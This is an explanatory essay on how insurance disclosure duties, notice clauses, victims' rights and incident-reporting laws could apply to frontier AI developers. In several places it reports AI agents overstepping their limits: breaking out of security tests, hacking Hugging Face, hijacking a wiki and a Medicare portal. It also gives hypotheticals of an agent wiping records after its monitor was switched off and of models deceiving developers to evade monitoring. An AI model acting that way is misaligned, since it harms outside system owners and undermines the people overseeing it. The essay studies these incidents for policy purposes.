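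Directors can buy separate cover that the insurer promises never to rescind. It typically pays when the company can't or won't cover a director's losses, so it protects an innocent director's personal assets even if the finance chief lied to the insurer. The insurer may still refuse to pay for a director's own proven fraud. This cover may give directors less reason to check what the company tells its insurers. But Conley did not know about the shipments when Lowber signed, so her fear of losing cover could hardly have made him more honest.

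In London, large buyers often negotiate a clause that lets the insurer void the policy only for fraud. Some versions also stop the insurer from reducing claims proportionately for honest mistakes. A policy with that wording would deter lying about as well as Washington's law does, since the insurer would have to find the false answer and prove fraud. English law allows such clauses because the restrictions on contracting out of the Insurance Act protect policyholders rather than insurers.

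### A developer with six layers of cover

Suppose a frontier developer's broker arranges $300 million of liability cover in six layers of $50 million, each from a different insurer. The developer has falsely stated that none of its agents ever broke into an outside system. An agent then causes a $300 million loss.

All six insurers would have to succeed to void the whole $300 million. Each has its own contract and may have to prove what its own underwriter would have done. If the loss were only $100 million, the top four insurers would have nothing to pay and little reason to join an expensive dispute. If the broker had negotiated a generous severability clause with the first insurer, the others would probably have to accept it too, unless their policies specifically provided otherwise.

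An excess insurer can use the same principle in its own favour. Zurich, one of HealthSouth's excess insurers, had listed the company's annual and quarterly reports among the documents it relied on, and insurers above it argued that they were entitled to rely on that list too. If the developer's third insurer listed the developer's published system cards in the same way, a false statement in a card could give that insurer grounds to rescind, although the severability clause would still limit whose knowledge counted.

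If only the third insurer rescinds, the developer has a $50 million gap in the middle of its cover. The insurers above the gap may argue that they owe nothing until someone has paid that $50 million. A company as rich as Anthropic could pay it, but a start-up that couldn't might lose the use of all the cover above the gap.

The broker may not get all the wording it wants. Executives won severability clauses when insurers were eager for their business, but insurers in 2026 are reluctant to cover AI developers at all. A developer that struggles to find $300 million of cover might have to accept an exception for whoever signs the application, or a warranty about testing. Insurers would probably demand harsher terms after the first very large AI claim, as directors' insurers did after Enron.

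Even with harsher terms, the dispute would probably end in a settlement. Several senior executives at HealthSouth had pleaded guilty, and its insurers had contested cover or sent notices of rescission. The insurers still agreed to pay $230 million, according to the company's *Settlement Agreement and Policy Release*. In return, HealthSouth and the directors and officers who settled gave up any bad-faith claims against the insurers. The payment was just over half of a $445 million deal with investors, and the rest came in shares and warrants (HealthSouth, 2006). It drew on policies from several years, so dividing it by the $200 million limit for 2001–02 would not show what share of their exposure the insurers paid.

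If insurers always discover a lie but then settle, the developer may still profit from it. The reckless developer saves $9 million a year by understating its risk. Suppose its insurers settle a $300 million claim for 60%. The developer loses the other $120 million, but at a 4% annual chance of an accident, that loss averages only $4.8 million a year. Honesty would save the developer money only if the insurers paid less than a quarter of the claim.

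## Do the duties reach incidents that happen after the policy is bought?

In England, the duty of fair presentation ends when the developer and its insurer make the contract, and returns only when the developer asks to renew the policy or change what it covers. If a developer signs a one-year policy in January and one of its agents breaks into someone else's network in March, this duty does not oblige the developer to tell its insurer about the break-in when it happens.

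In the Court of Appeal's *K/S Merc-Scandia XXXXII v Certain Lloyd's Underwriters & Ors* (2001), Lord Justice Longmore explained that an insurer can't demand information that merely shows it has made a bad bargain. The duty doesn't revive even if the insurer has a right to cancel the policy part-way through, which would make news of the break-in especially useful to it. American rules about applications also mainly concern what the buyer said or hid before the insurer agreed to the contract.

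Section 17 of the 1906 Act seemed to extend the duties past the purchase of the policy, because it required utmost good faith without saying when the requirement ended. Insurers argued that a policyholder who held something back during the policy could lose all of its cover. The leading decision on that argument is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001).

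In May 1990, two days after the *Star Sea* left Nicaragua, an engineer's torch started a fire in the ship's engine-room workshop. The master took about two and a half hours to decide to use the carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out. The insurers argued, among other things, that the owners had culpably withheld information while pursuing their claim.

The owners won. Lord Clyde accepted that good faith continues after the contract begins, but thought the openness it requires varies with the stage of the relationship. An insurer relies heavily on what the buyer volunteers when deciding whether to sell a policy, but can use the court's procedures to get the facts it needs when disputing a claim. The Court of Appeal has read the case to mean that a policyholder making a claim has to be honest but does not have to volunteer everything.

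The Insurance Act 2015 then abolished the insurer's right to avoid a policy for a breach of the general duty of good faith. An English insurer that wants to learn about the break-in in March therefore has to rely mostly on the policy terms it wrote in January.

### What the policy can require

Most liability policies have a notice clause. The policy in *Merc-Scandia* required the insured, a firm of ship repairers, to give "prompt written notice" of any occurrence that might result in a claim and to keep the underwriters "fully advised" afterwards. Longmore pointed out that an innocent breach of such a clause is still a breach, so a developer that forgets to notify its insurer has broken its contract.

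The consequences of forgetting to notify the insurer depend on the policy's wording. If the policy makes notice a condition of payment, an English insurer can refuse a late claim without showing that the delay caused harm. Otherwise, the insurer can usually recover only the loss that the delay caused, which may be nothing. Many American states require an insurer to show that late notice harmed it, but their courts often strictly enforce the reporting deadlines in claims-made policies.

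A claims-made policy covers claims made, or circumstances reported to the insurer, during its period, regardless of when the underlying act took place. Suppose an agent copies a customer's files in October 2026, and the customer sues in March 2028. The developer's 2026 policy covers the lawsuit only if the developer described the incident to that insurer before the policy expired. The 2028 policy probably excludes incidents that the developer already knew about when it bought the policy, and if the developer hid this one, the insurer may also be able to void the policy.

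This gives developers a strong reason to report incidents early and in detail, because a vague message such as "our agents may have accessed outside systems" might not count as notice. A developer that expects a harsher policy next year may send its insurer a long list of incidents in the last week of December.

But the list will contain only events that could lead to a claim. A model that breaks out of a simulated network in a test has harmed nobody, so an ordinary notice clause doesn't require the developer to report it. English courts have read clauses about circumstances "likely" to produce a claim as requiring at least a 50% chance of one. An insurer that wants to hear about less probable claims should write "may" instead of "likely".

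The insurer needs a clause requiring the developer to report changes in the risk if it is to learn about new capabilities. English judges tend to read general clauses like this narrowly, because almost everything a business does alters its risk a little. A clause for a frontier developer should therefore name the events that must be reported. It might require a report within ten days if a model completes more than a quarter of a fixed set of intrusion tasks, or if engineers give an unreleased model access to the internet.

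The policy could also require the developer to send the insurer its incident log every three months. According to the Court of Appeal, breaking a promise to provide information normally leads only to a claim for damages, so the insurer should state in the policy what happens if the log doesn't arrive. If the policy gives the insurer no right to information, the developer doesn't have to answer an email asking about incidents, but any answer it gives must not materially misrepresent the facts.

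### Lying about an incident

In *Merc-Scandia*, shipowners sued a firm of ship repairers over an engine explosion. One of the two brothers who ran the firm forged a letter to help move the case from London to Trinidad. The insurers were paying for the firm's defence, and the lawyers they had appointed used the letter in good faith. When the forgery was discovered, the insurers tried to avoid the whole policy.

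The Court of Appeal refused to release the insurers from liability. The place of trial did not affect what they owed, and the brothers had been trying to deceive the shipowners. Longmore thought it "absurdly disproportionate" to release insurers from a debt they had always owed because the policyholder had been too eager to help them defeat a claim.

The insurers couldn't use the rule against fraudulent claims either. Under a liability policy, the policyholder has no claim on its insurer until a judgment, settlement or arbitration award establishes what the policyholder owes the victim. The forgery dated from 1992, but the judgment came only in 1997. An AI developer could likewise give its insurer a false account of an incident years before it had a claim to which the rule could apply.

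A developer that exaggerates a claim can lose the whole claim. If it owes the hospitals $100 million and adds $20 million of invented costs, an English insurer can refuse to pay any of the $120 million. The insurer can also end the policy from the date of the fraud and keep the premium, though it still has to pay for earlier losses.

Policyholders may still be paid after telling other lies. In the UK Supreme Court case *Versloot Dredging BV and anr v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), a flood had destroyed the main engine of the ship *DC Merwestone*, and the owners claimed about €3.24 million. They told the insurers' lawyers that, according to the crew, the bilge alarm had sounded at noon, but nobody could investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. The owners had invented this story to speed up payment and to draw attention away from defects for which they might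 be responsible. The policy turned out to cover the loss whether or not the story was true.

Two lower courts had let the insurers refuse the entire claim, but the Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to one. Quadrant Chambers' *Supreme Court rules that a “collateral lie” does not lead to forfeiture* quotes Lord Sumption's definition of a collateral lie as one that, once the court has found the facts, has "no relevance to the insured's right to recover". The majority reasoned that such a lie neither benefits the policyholder nor harms the insurer, which pays only what it already owed. Lord Mance dissented and would have barred the claim if the lie had seemed, when the owners told it, to improve their prospects significantly.

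Suppose an agent wipes the hospitals' records because an engineer had switched off its monitor to save time, and the developer tells its insurer that the monitor crashed. If the policy covers employees' carelessness, the developer can still collect its $100 million. The majority's result is fair to a policyholder with a valid claim, but the insurer also uses accounts of past accidents to price new policies, and this false one would lead it to blame unreliable software instead of careless staff.

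The developer takes a risk by lying, because it may not know at the time whether the truth would defeat its claim. If it had warranted that the monitor would always run, the lie would be material. But the truth would probably have defeated the claim too, so the developer has only a little more to lose by lying.

American policies often include a clause that voids coverage if the policyholder lies about anything material to the insurer's investigation, and such a clause can cover more lies. In 1884, the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal of a fire claim because the owner had lied under oath about how he had bought and paid for his goods, even though he lied to protect his credit rather than to cheat the insurers.

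### What the lawyers keep out of writing

Suppose reporting an incident adds $1 million to the developer's premium in each of the next three years, and any resulting claim would be for $100 million. Reporting then saves money on average if the chance of a claim is above 3%. Below that, a developer looking only at average costs would rather not report. In England it would gain little by waiting, because it must disclose the incident at renewal anyway if it is material. In New York it may save the whole $3 million if the renewal form has no question about such incidents.

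A written record can also help the people suing the developer. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after an agent running on its models escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models’ Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). A lawyer advising another developer would notice that a count of incidents can help the other side.

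A company that is being sued can use legal privilege to withhold certain communications with its lawyers and, in America, many documents prepared for a lawsuit. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods examined what companies do to keep that protection after a cyberattack. They interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

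Cyber insurers commonly offer a policyholder a list of approved law firms. The lawyer then hires the investigators, so that their findings are more likely to count as privileged. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client, and limited who inside the company could see the conclusions. Lawyers sometimes asked for no written report. They had reason to worry that a report would be disclosed, because in 2020 a federal court had ordered the bank Capital One to give customers suing it an outside firm's report on its data breach.

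Interviews can show how this practice works, but not what share of investigations it affects. Trout, who is much more hopeful about insurers than Schwarcz and Wolff, also writes that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, which hampers learning. Schwarcz and Wolff noted that the lawyers' caution also leaves gaps in insurers' own claims records. An insurer that pays for a lawyer to limit a claim can therefore have less information when it prices the next year's policy.

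For an AI developer, the damage would appear at renewal. Privilege protects what the investigators told the lawyer, but not the fact that an engineer switched off the monitor. An English developer must still disclose that fact if it is material, but its risk manager may find nothing about it in the company's files. If the investigators told the general counsel their findings by phone, the law probably treats the company as knowing them, but the insurer will find that very hard to prove.

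Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed protecting the confidentiality of incident investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, while requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. Investigators could then write things down again without hiding the basic facts from victims.

### Telling the insurer is not telling the public

Even if a developer promptly gives its insurer a full and truthful account of an incident, the insurer has no general duty to pass it on to regulators, customers or the public, and has usually promised to keep it confidential. Insurance law does not require the developer to tell anyone else either. The developer may even have a reason to stay silent, because liability policies usually forbid the policyholder from admitting liability without the insurer's consent. A cautious lawyer may also advise against describing what happened, although that is not the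 same as admitting fault.

Honest reports to an insurer could still make it riskier for a developer to lie to the public. If a developer tells its insurer about seven incidents and the public about three, a court may later order disclosure of the insurer's file, which would reveal the discrepancy. An executive who foresees this could correct the public figure or tell the insurer about only three incidents.

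Voluntary disclosure also depends on how a developer classifies an incident. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, but had considered the wiki incident a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared. A law or insurance clause would avoid this problem if it based the duty to disclose on what happened to the outside system.

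The table compares an ordinary notice clause with the main reporting rules for frontier developers, as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice clause in a liability policy | Anything that may lead to a claim | Usually "prompt" | The insurer | Loss of cover for the claim, if the policy makes notice a condition |
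| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | 72 hours | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
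| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | None under the code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Besides deaths and injuries, SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which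 had once opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so as worded it could apply to a lie on an insurance form, but it doesn't require a developer to volunteer information.

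SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed the group. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A risk manager who noticed that the insurance form did not match the company's public statements might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an insurer.

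The RAISE Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes smaller models however capable they are. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California exempts its reports too, though it is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. So officials will learn more from these laws than customers will. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) places the new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers, but that doesn't entitle the insurers to read a developer's reports.

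A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the Act since August 2026.

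These fines are small for a large developer. If an incident has a 2% chance of leading to a $100 million claim, losing cover by failing to notify the insurer has an expected cost of $2 million, twice the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation. But the state can fine a developer even if no claim follows and even if the developer has no insurance.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how little these duties can overlap. In 2026, OpenAI researched medical spending with an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

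Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first announced.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government inbox for security tips from the public, and staff there first noticed the message almost 36 hours later.

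OpenAI's insurance terms are not public, so the table uses a hypothetical developer with the same timeline. Its policy runs for all of 2026 and requires the developer to notify the insurer promptly of anything that may lead to a claim and to keep the insurer informed afterwards.

| Date | What happened | What the insurer could have demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Probably nothing yet, if nobody at the company knew |
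| 12 August, at the latest | The security team recorded the incident | Prompt notice, if Australia might make a claim |
| 10 September | The company emailed the Australian government | A copy of the email and any later findings |
| 24 September | Albanese made the breach public | The same, with little room left to argue that no claim could follow |

In August, the developer could have argued that no claim was likely. ABC News reports that the agent had accessed no personal information, and that the deputy prime minister called the material "not particularly sensitive". But the government later closed the portal and moved its data, and might want someone to pay for that. If the clause required notice of incidents that "may" lead to a claim, the safe course would have been to notify the insurer in mid-August, but the developer could have waited if notice was required only when a claim was "likely".

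Without a notice clause, the insurer could not have demanded anything until the developer made a claim or sought to renew, so the renewal date would matter a great deal. A developer that renewed an English policy on 1 July would probably not have breached its duty by leaving the incident out, since a reasonable search is unlikely to include billions of agent runs. By 1 September, the incident was in the security team's records, and a risk manager who asked that team would have learned about it. A developer that renewed that day should have disclosed the incident as a material fact, nine days before it told Australia.

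Even full compliance with the policy would not have helped the Australian government. If the developer had written to its insurer on 13 August, the insurer could have kept the letter confidential, and the government would still have waited until 10 September.

The reporting laws would probably not have helped either. SB 53 seems not to have required a report, because the breach caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and the agent deceived an outside computer system rather than its own developer. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition of a critical safety incident would probably have excluded this one. The EU code comes closer to requiring a report, because under it developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. But this breach was probably not serious enough, the rules probably did not cover an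 internal agent acting in Australia, and any report would have gone to Brussels.

Information Age writes that the breach has given the Australian government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If that law required developers to notify a system's owner within 72 hours of discovering that their agents had entered it without permission, a developer that discovered such a breach on 12 August would have to report it by 15 August.

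## How could hidden facts cost the developer without leaving victims unpaid?

Voiding a policy punishes a developer that hid facts from its insurer, but it can hurt the developer's victims even more. Suppose the hospitals in the earlier example win $100 million in damages, but the developer is bankrupt and has almost no money left. If the policy stands, the insurer pays the hospitals. If the insurer voids it because the developer concealed an earlier break-in, the hospitals get almost nothing, even though they had no part in the concealment.

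A company as rich as Anthropic could pay the hospitals itself. The conflict arises when a developer causes more harm than it can pay for.

England's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 partly protects people in the hospitals' position. Without such a law, all of a bankrupt company's creditors would share its insurance money. If the developer owed the hospitals $100 million and everyone else $900 million, and a $100 million insurance payment was its only asset, the hospitals would collect $10 million. The Act transfers the developer's rights against its insurer to the hospitals, so they can sue the insurer directly for the full $100 million.

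But the hospitals receive only the rights the developer had. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), the insurer can use every defence against them that it could have used against the developer, with three exceptions:

- Victims can meet some policy conditions themselves, for example by notifying the insurer of a claim in time.
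- If the developer no longer exists, the insurer can't complain that it has stopped helping with the claim.
- Except in some marine cases, the insurer can't insist that the developer pay the victims before it claims on the policy.

None of these helps if the developer misled the insurer when it bought the policy. If the developer lied deliberately, the insurer would owe the hospitals nothing. If the developer made a careless mistake that cut the premium from $10 million to $6 million, the insurer would owe them $60 million.

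Victims can also go unpaid because of less serious failures. Stewarts' *Insureds breaches of conditions precedent preclude third parties recovering from insurers* describes two people with injury claims against companies that later became insolvent. The insurers did not have to pay because the companies had not complied with their policies' terms. Simmons & Simmons' *Third Party Rights Against Insurers* describes a case of this kind in which the policy covered assaults by the company's employees, but the insurer relied on a breach of the clause about notifying claims.

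### How compulsory motor insurance protects victims

British law treats motor insurance differently because it makes drivers buy cover for the benefit of the people they might injure. Suppose a driver hides a drink-driving conviction from her insurer and then knocks down a cyclist. *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 151* (1988) requires the insurer to pay the cyclist's judgment even if the insurer is entitled to void the policy or has already done so. The section caps payment for property damage at £1.2 million per accident, but not payment for injuries. The insurer can then recover from the driver whatever it would not otherwise have owed.

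Until 2019, insurers could avoid this by getting a court to declare that they were entitled to void the policy. An insurer could start its action for a declaration as late as three months after the victim had sued (James 2019, *The Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019*), so it could wait for an accident before checking the driver's answers.

In a case brought by the road safety charity RoadPeace, the government conceded that this exception was incompatible with EU law, according to Mondaq's *Road Traffic Act government declares intention to amend section 152*. But the exception survived for a while. 12KBW's *Motor insurance the death of a declaration* reports that in *Colley v Shuker* (2019), a High Court judge held that an insurer could still rely on its declaration.

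The government then changed the rule, with effect from 1 November 2019. Under *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 152* (1988), a declaration now frees the insurer only if the insurer obtained it before the accident, so the insurer has to discover the lie and go to court by then.

If Parliament wrote a similar rule for AI developers, the hospitals would receive their full $100 million after the careless mistake. The insurer would bear $60 million of that and could claim the other $40 million from the developer.

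The Michigan Supreme Court moved in the other direction in *Titan v Hyten* in 2012. McKinley Hyten had told her insurer, Titan, that she had a valid driving licence when hers was suspended, and she later injured two people in a crash. Michigan courts had previously stopped insurers from using a lie against innocent victims if the insurer could easily have discovered it. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule, although Titan could have checked Hyten's licence before selling the policy. Titan accepted that it owed the minimum cover required by law, and the dispute was about the higher limits Hyten had bought.

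In *Bazzi v Sentinel* (2018), the same court applied this reasoning to compulsory benefits. Ali Bazzi claimed medical and other benefits after a crash, under a policy that someone else had allegedly obtained by fraud. The court held that Sentinel had no automatic right to rescind the policy against him, but that his innocence didn't guarantee payment either. Because rescission is an equitable remedy, the trial judge had to weigh what was fair between them.

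Later Michigan decisions list factors for judges to weigh, such as how carefully the insurer checked the application and whether the victim could get compensation elsewhere. The hospitals would have a strong case on both points if their insurer had asked two vague questions about AI and the developer was bankrupt. But they would have to argue about fairness in court before being paid, and another victim of the same accident might get a different result. Michigan also has a fallback scheme that pays basic benefits to people injured in crashes when no insurer has to, but no such scheme exists for victims of AI agents.

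### What nuclear insurers ask for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022), which licenses American nuclear plants, publishes a liability policy that it accepts as proof of insurance. In it, the insurers agree to pay "in reliance upon the statements in the declarations", the part of the policy that identifies the operator and the plant. That wording gives them some basis for complaining about a false statement, but the policy also gives them other ways to learn about the plant.

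The insurers may at any time inspect the operator's facility and examine any of its books and records that relate to the insurance. If an inspector believes that a condition is unduly dangerous, the insurers may ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator doesn't, the insurers may suspend its cover by notifying the operator and the regulator. The suspension starts at midnight on the regulator's next business day after it receives the notice, and ends when the insurers confirm in writing that the operator has corrected the problem.

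Suppose an AI policy worked in the same way. On Monday, an inspector finds that the developer has switched off the monitor on its internal agents and asks the developer to switch it back on. The developer refuses, and on Tuesday the insurer notifies a regulator. Cover stops at midnight on Wednesday. Victims of an accident on Monday can still collect, whereas rescission would have cancelled their protection too.

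The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, also lets the Commission require operators and insurers to waive certain defences. The waivers cover the victim's own conduct, the operator's lack of fault, charitable or governmental immunity, and some time limits for suing. They apply only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation and substantial damage outside the plant. Five deaths or hospitalisations within 30 days, or $5 million of damage, can meet the damage test. The Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify.

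These waivers help victims prove that somebody owes them money, but they do not directly address an insurer's complaint that the operator lied about its plant.

The size of the industry's shared cover matters more if one operator's policy fails. The eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (1960), as amended, requires a large reactor to have $500 million of primary cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors in the United States, these contributions could total about $15 billion. Most of the money after a very large accident would therefore come from companies that had no part in the lie.

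### Paying the victims first

An AI law could copy section 151 and require the insurer to pay victims before recovering the money from the developer. The table applies this to a developer that lied and then caused a $300 million loss. It ignores premiums and legal costs, and assumes that the insurer proves the lie.

| Developer's assets | If the insurer voids the policy | If the insurer pays first and then recovers |
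|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Victims get $60 million, all from the developer | Victims get $300 million, of which the insurer bears at least $240 million |
| $20 billion | Victims get $300 million, all from the developer | Victims get $300 million, and the insurer recovers it all |

The developer loses the same amount under either rule, so paying the victims first doesn't make lying more attractive, provided that insurers catch as many lies as before.

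However, honest developers would help pay for the poorer company's lie. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers for $300 million each. Nine truthfully report a 1% chance of a loss, and the tenth has only $60 million and says 1% when its real chance is 4%. Even if the insurer always catches the lie and recovers the $60 million, it must charge each developer about $3.7 million to break even. If the tenth had told the truth and paid $12 million for its own risk, the other nine would have paid $3 million each.

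The insurer would also have less reason to investigate. It could save up to $300 million by voiding the poor developer's policy, but could recover at most $60 million from the developer, and perhaps nothing if banks had first claim on its assets. If the insurer stopped checking, lying would become safer for the developer. An insurer that expected this would at least have reason to look more closely before selling the policy, when it could still refuse the developer.

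### Four ways to find out sooner

An insurer with inspection rights could find a disabled monitor before anyone was hurt, and the threat of suspended cover would give the developer an immediate reason to fix it. But suspension removes cover when an accident seems most likely. If the developer keeps running the system anyway, the next victims have no insurance to claim on. In the nuclear industry, insurers notify an agency that can order a plant to shut down. American AI developers do not need an operating licence, so a law would also have to forbid them from running the dangerous system without cover. Even that would not help if the developer had already published the model's weights, because other people could keep running it.

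If named officers signed the developer's statements, some of the penalty would fall on the people who knew the truth. The head of safety could sign the test results and the head of security the incident log. If one of them lied, the insurer would still pay the victims but could recover the money from that officer as well as from the company. In the Cutter & Buck case, by contrast, every director lost cover because of what one signer knew. American securities law offers a precedent. Since 2002, it has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

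But an officer who might have to pay personally has a reason not to learn too much. ICS's president certified answers about login security only to the best of the signer's knowledge, which made a false answer harder to punish. The insurer could instead ask the officer to certify that they had searched for problems, for example by asking every safety team for its results from the past three months. It would be much easier to prove that statement false. The officer's savings would still cover very little of a $300 million claim.

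Independent testing before cover begins would make the insurer less dependent on what the developer says, but it matters who hires the tester. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares testers chosen and paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to please the companies whose securities they rated. Weil prefers a tester that answers to an insurer, because the insurer loses money if the tester is wrong. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, started this way in 1894, backed by fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe.

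Even a test done honestly goes out of date when the model changes, and the developer can still hide incidents and other models from the tester. Weil says the insurer should assess the risk again after any major change, such as a new training run for a frontier model or a decision to publish a model's weights. That depends on the developer reporting the change, so the insurer would still need the developer to have a duty to disclose, or a right to inspect.

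The last option is for insurers to pool data on incidents, so that each could learn from accidents it did not insure. The data might also expose lies, since a developer could not safely leave a break-in by its agent out of its next insurance application if a cloud company had reported it to the pool. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data in case people suing their customers get hold of it. Those people would have even more reason to seek a shared database. There are also so few frontier developers that a lawyer could often guess which one an anonymous entry described. The pool would probably need confidentiality rules like those Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed for cyberattacks.

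### Trout's mutual

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) combines several of these ideas. It proposes that the law should require the few frontier developers to insure specified catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies would have to cover risks that insurers usually exclude, such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Only insurers with strong financial ratings would qualify. A captive, which is an insurer owned by the developer, would not, because a subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its parent.

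That last restriction would create an immediate problem, because insurers would probably not offer enough cover. After talking to people in the industry, Trout expects that a few insurers might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Even if someone offered $2 billion at 10%, the premium would be $200 million a year, which Anthropic could afford but a smaller rival perhaps could not.

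Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The developers would pay premiums into it and get back any surplus. If they refused to set one up, the government could make the insurance industry form a joint pool to sell the cover, at a higher price. The American nuclear industry has both. The pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs its own engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers some of the industry's other risks.

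A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and those engineers would know what to ask a rival. The members would also have a financial reason to ask, because they would share the cost of the rival's accident. If five developers had equal shares in a mutual with no other resources, a $2 billion loss at one of them would cost each member $400 million.

Companies in the nuclear industry have some experience of policing one another. Members of Nuclear Electric must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts that an operator's managers once ignored warnings, so the institute took the warnings to the operator's board and the regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs, a penalty that did not depend on an accident happening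 or an insurer rescinding a policy.

AI developers might be less willing than nuclear operators to let competitors inspect them closely. Nuclear plants often sell electricity to customers who can't easily buy it from another plant. An AI developer that told a mutual about an unreleased model's abilities would be giving its closest rivals valuable information, unless the mutual kept its inspectors strictly separate from the members who own it. The members might also go easy on each other, since any of them could have the next embarrassing incident.

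Trout also argues that insurers manage a risk much better once they know they are covering it. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. A developer that reports a surprising test result gives its insurer a chance to plan for a danger it had not thought of, even if nobody can put a precise price on it.

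### What the sceptics say

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that any of this would make premiums depend on safety, because they expect AI insurers to price policies as crudely as cyber insurers have. They would rather have the government require audits, tests and reports of harm now. In 2012, the US government held a meeting about how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would collect data and spread good security practices. In 2022, Congress passed a law to have the government collect reports of attacks on critical infrastructure directly.

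Trout concedes that insurers will find it hard to price one developer's technology against another's, but argues that they can still refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards. The two sides are closer on mutuals because, according to Trout, even those who doubt that insurers make good regulators accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. The cyber insurance market that disappointed Schwarcz and Wolff had many competing insurers and thousands of customers, whereas Trout wants one insurer with a handful of very large customers. The cyber record is therefore weaker evidence against Trout's plan than against a general requirement to buy insurance.

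Compulsory insurance would also do little if developers were not legally responsible for the harm. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's draft AI policy report, argues that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear their costs. If the hospitals can't win a judgment against the developer, its liability insurer has nothing to pay, and the developer has little to lose by misleading the insurer.

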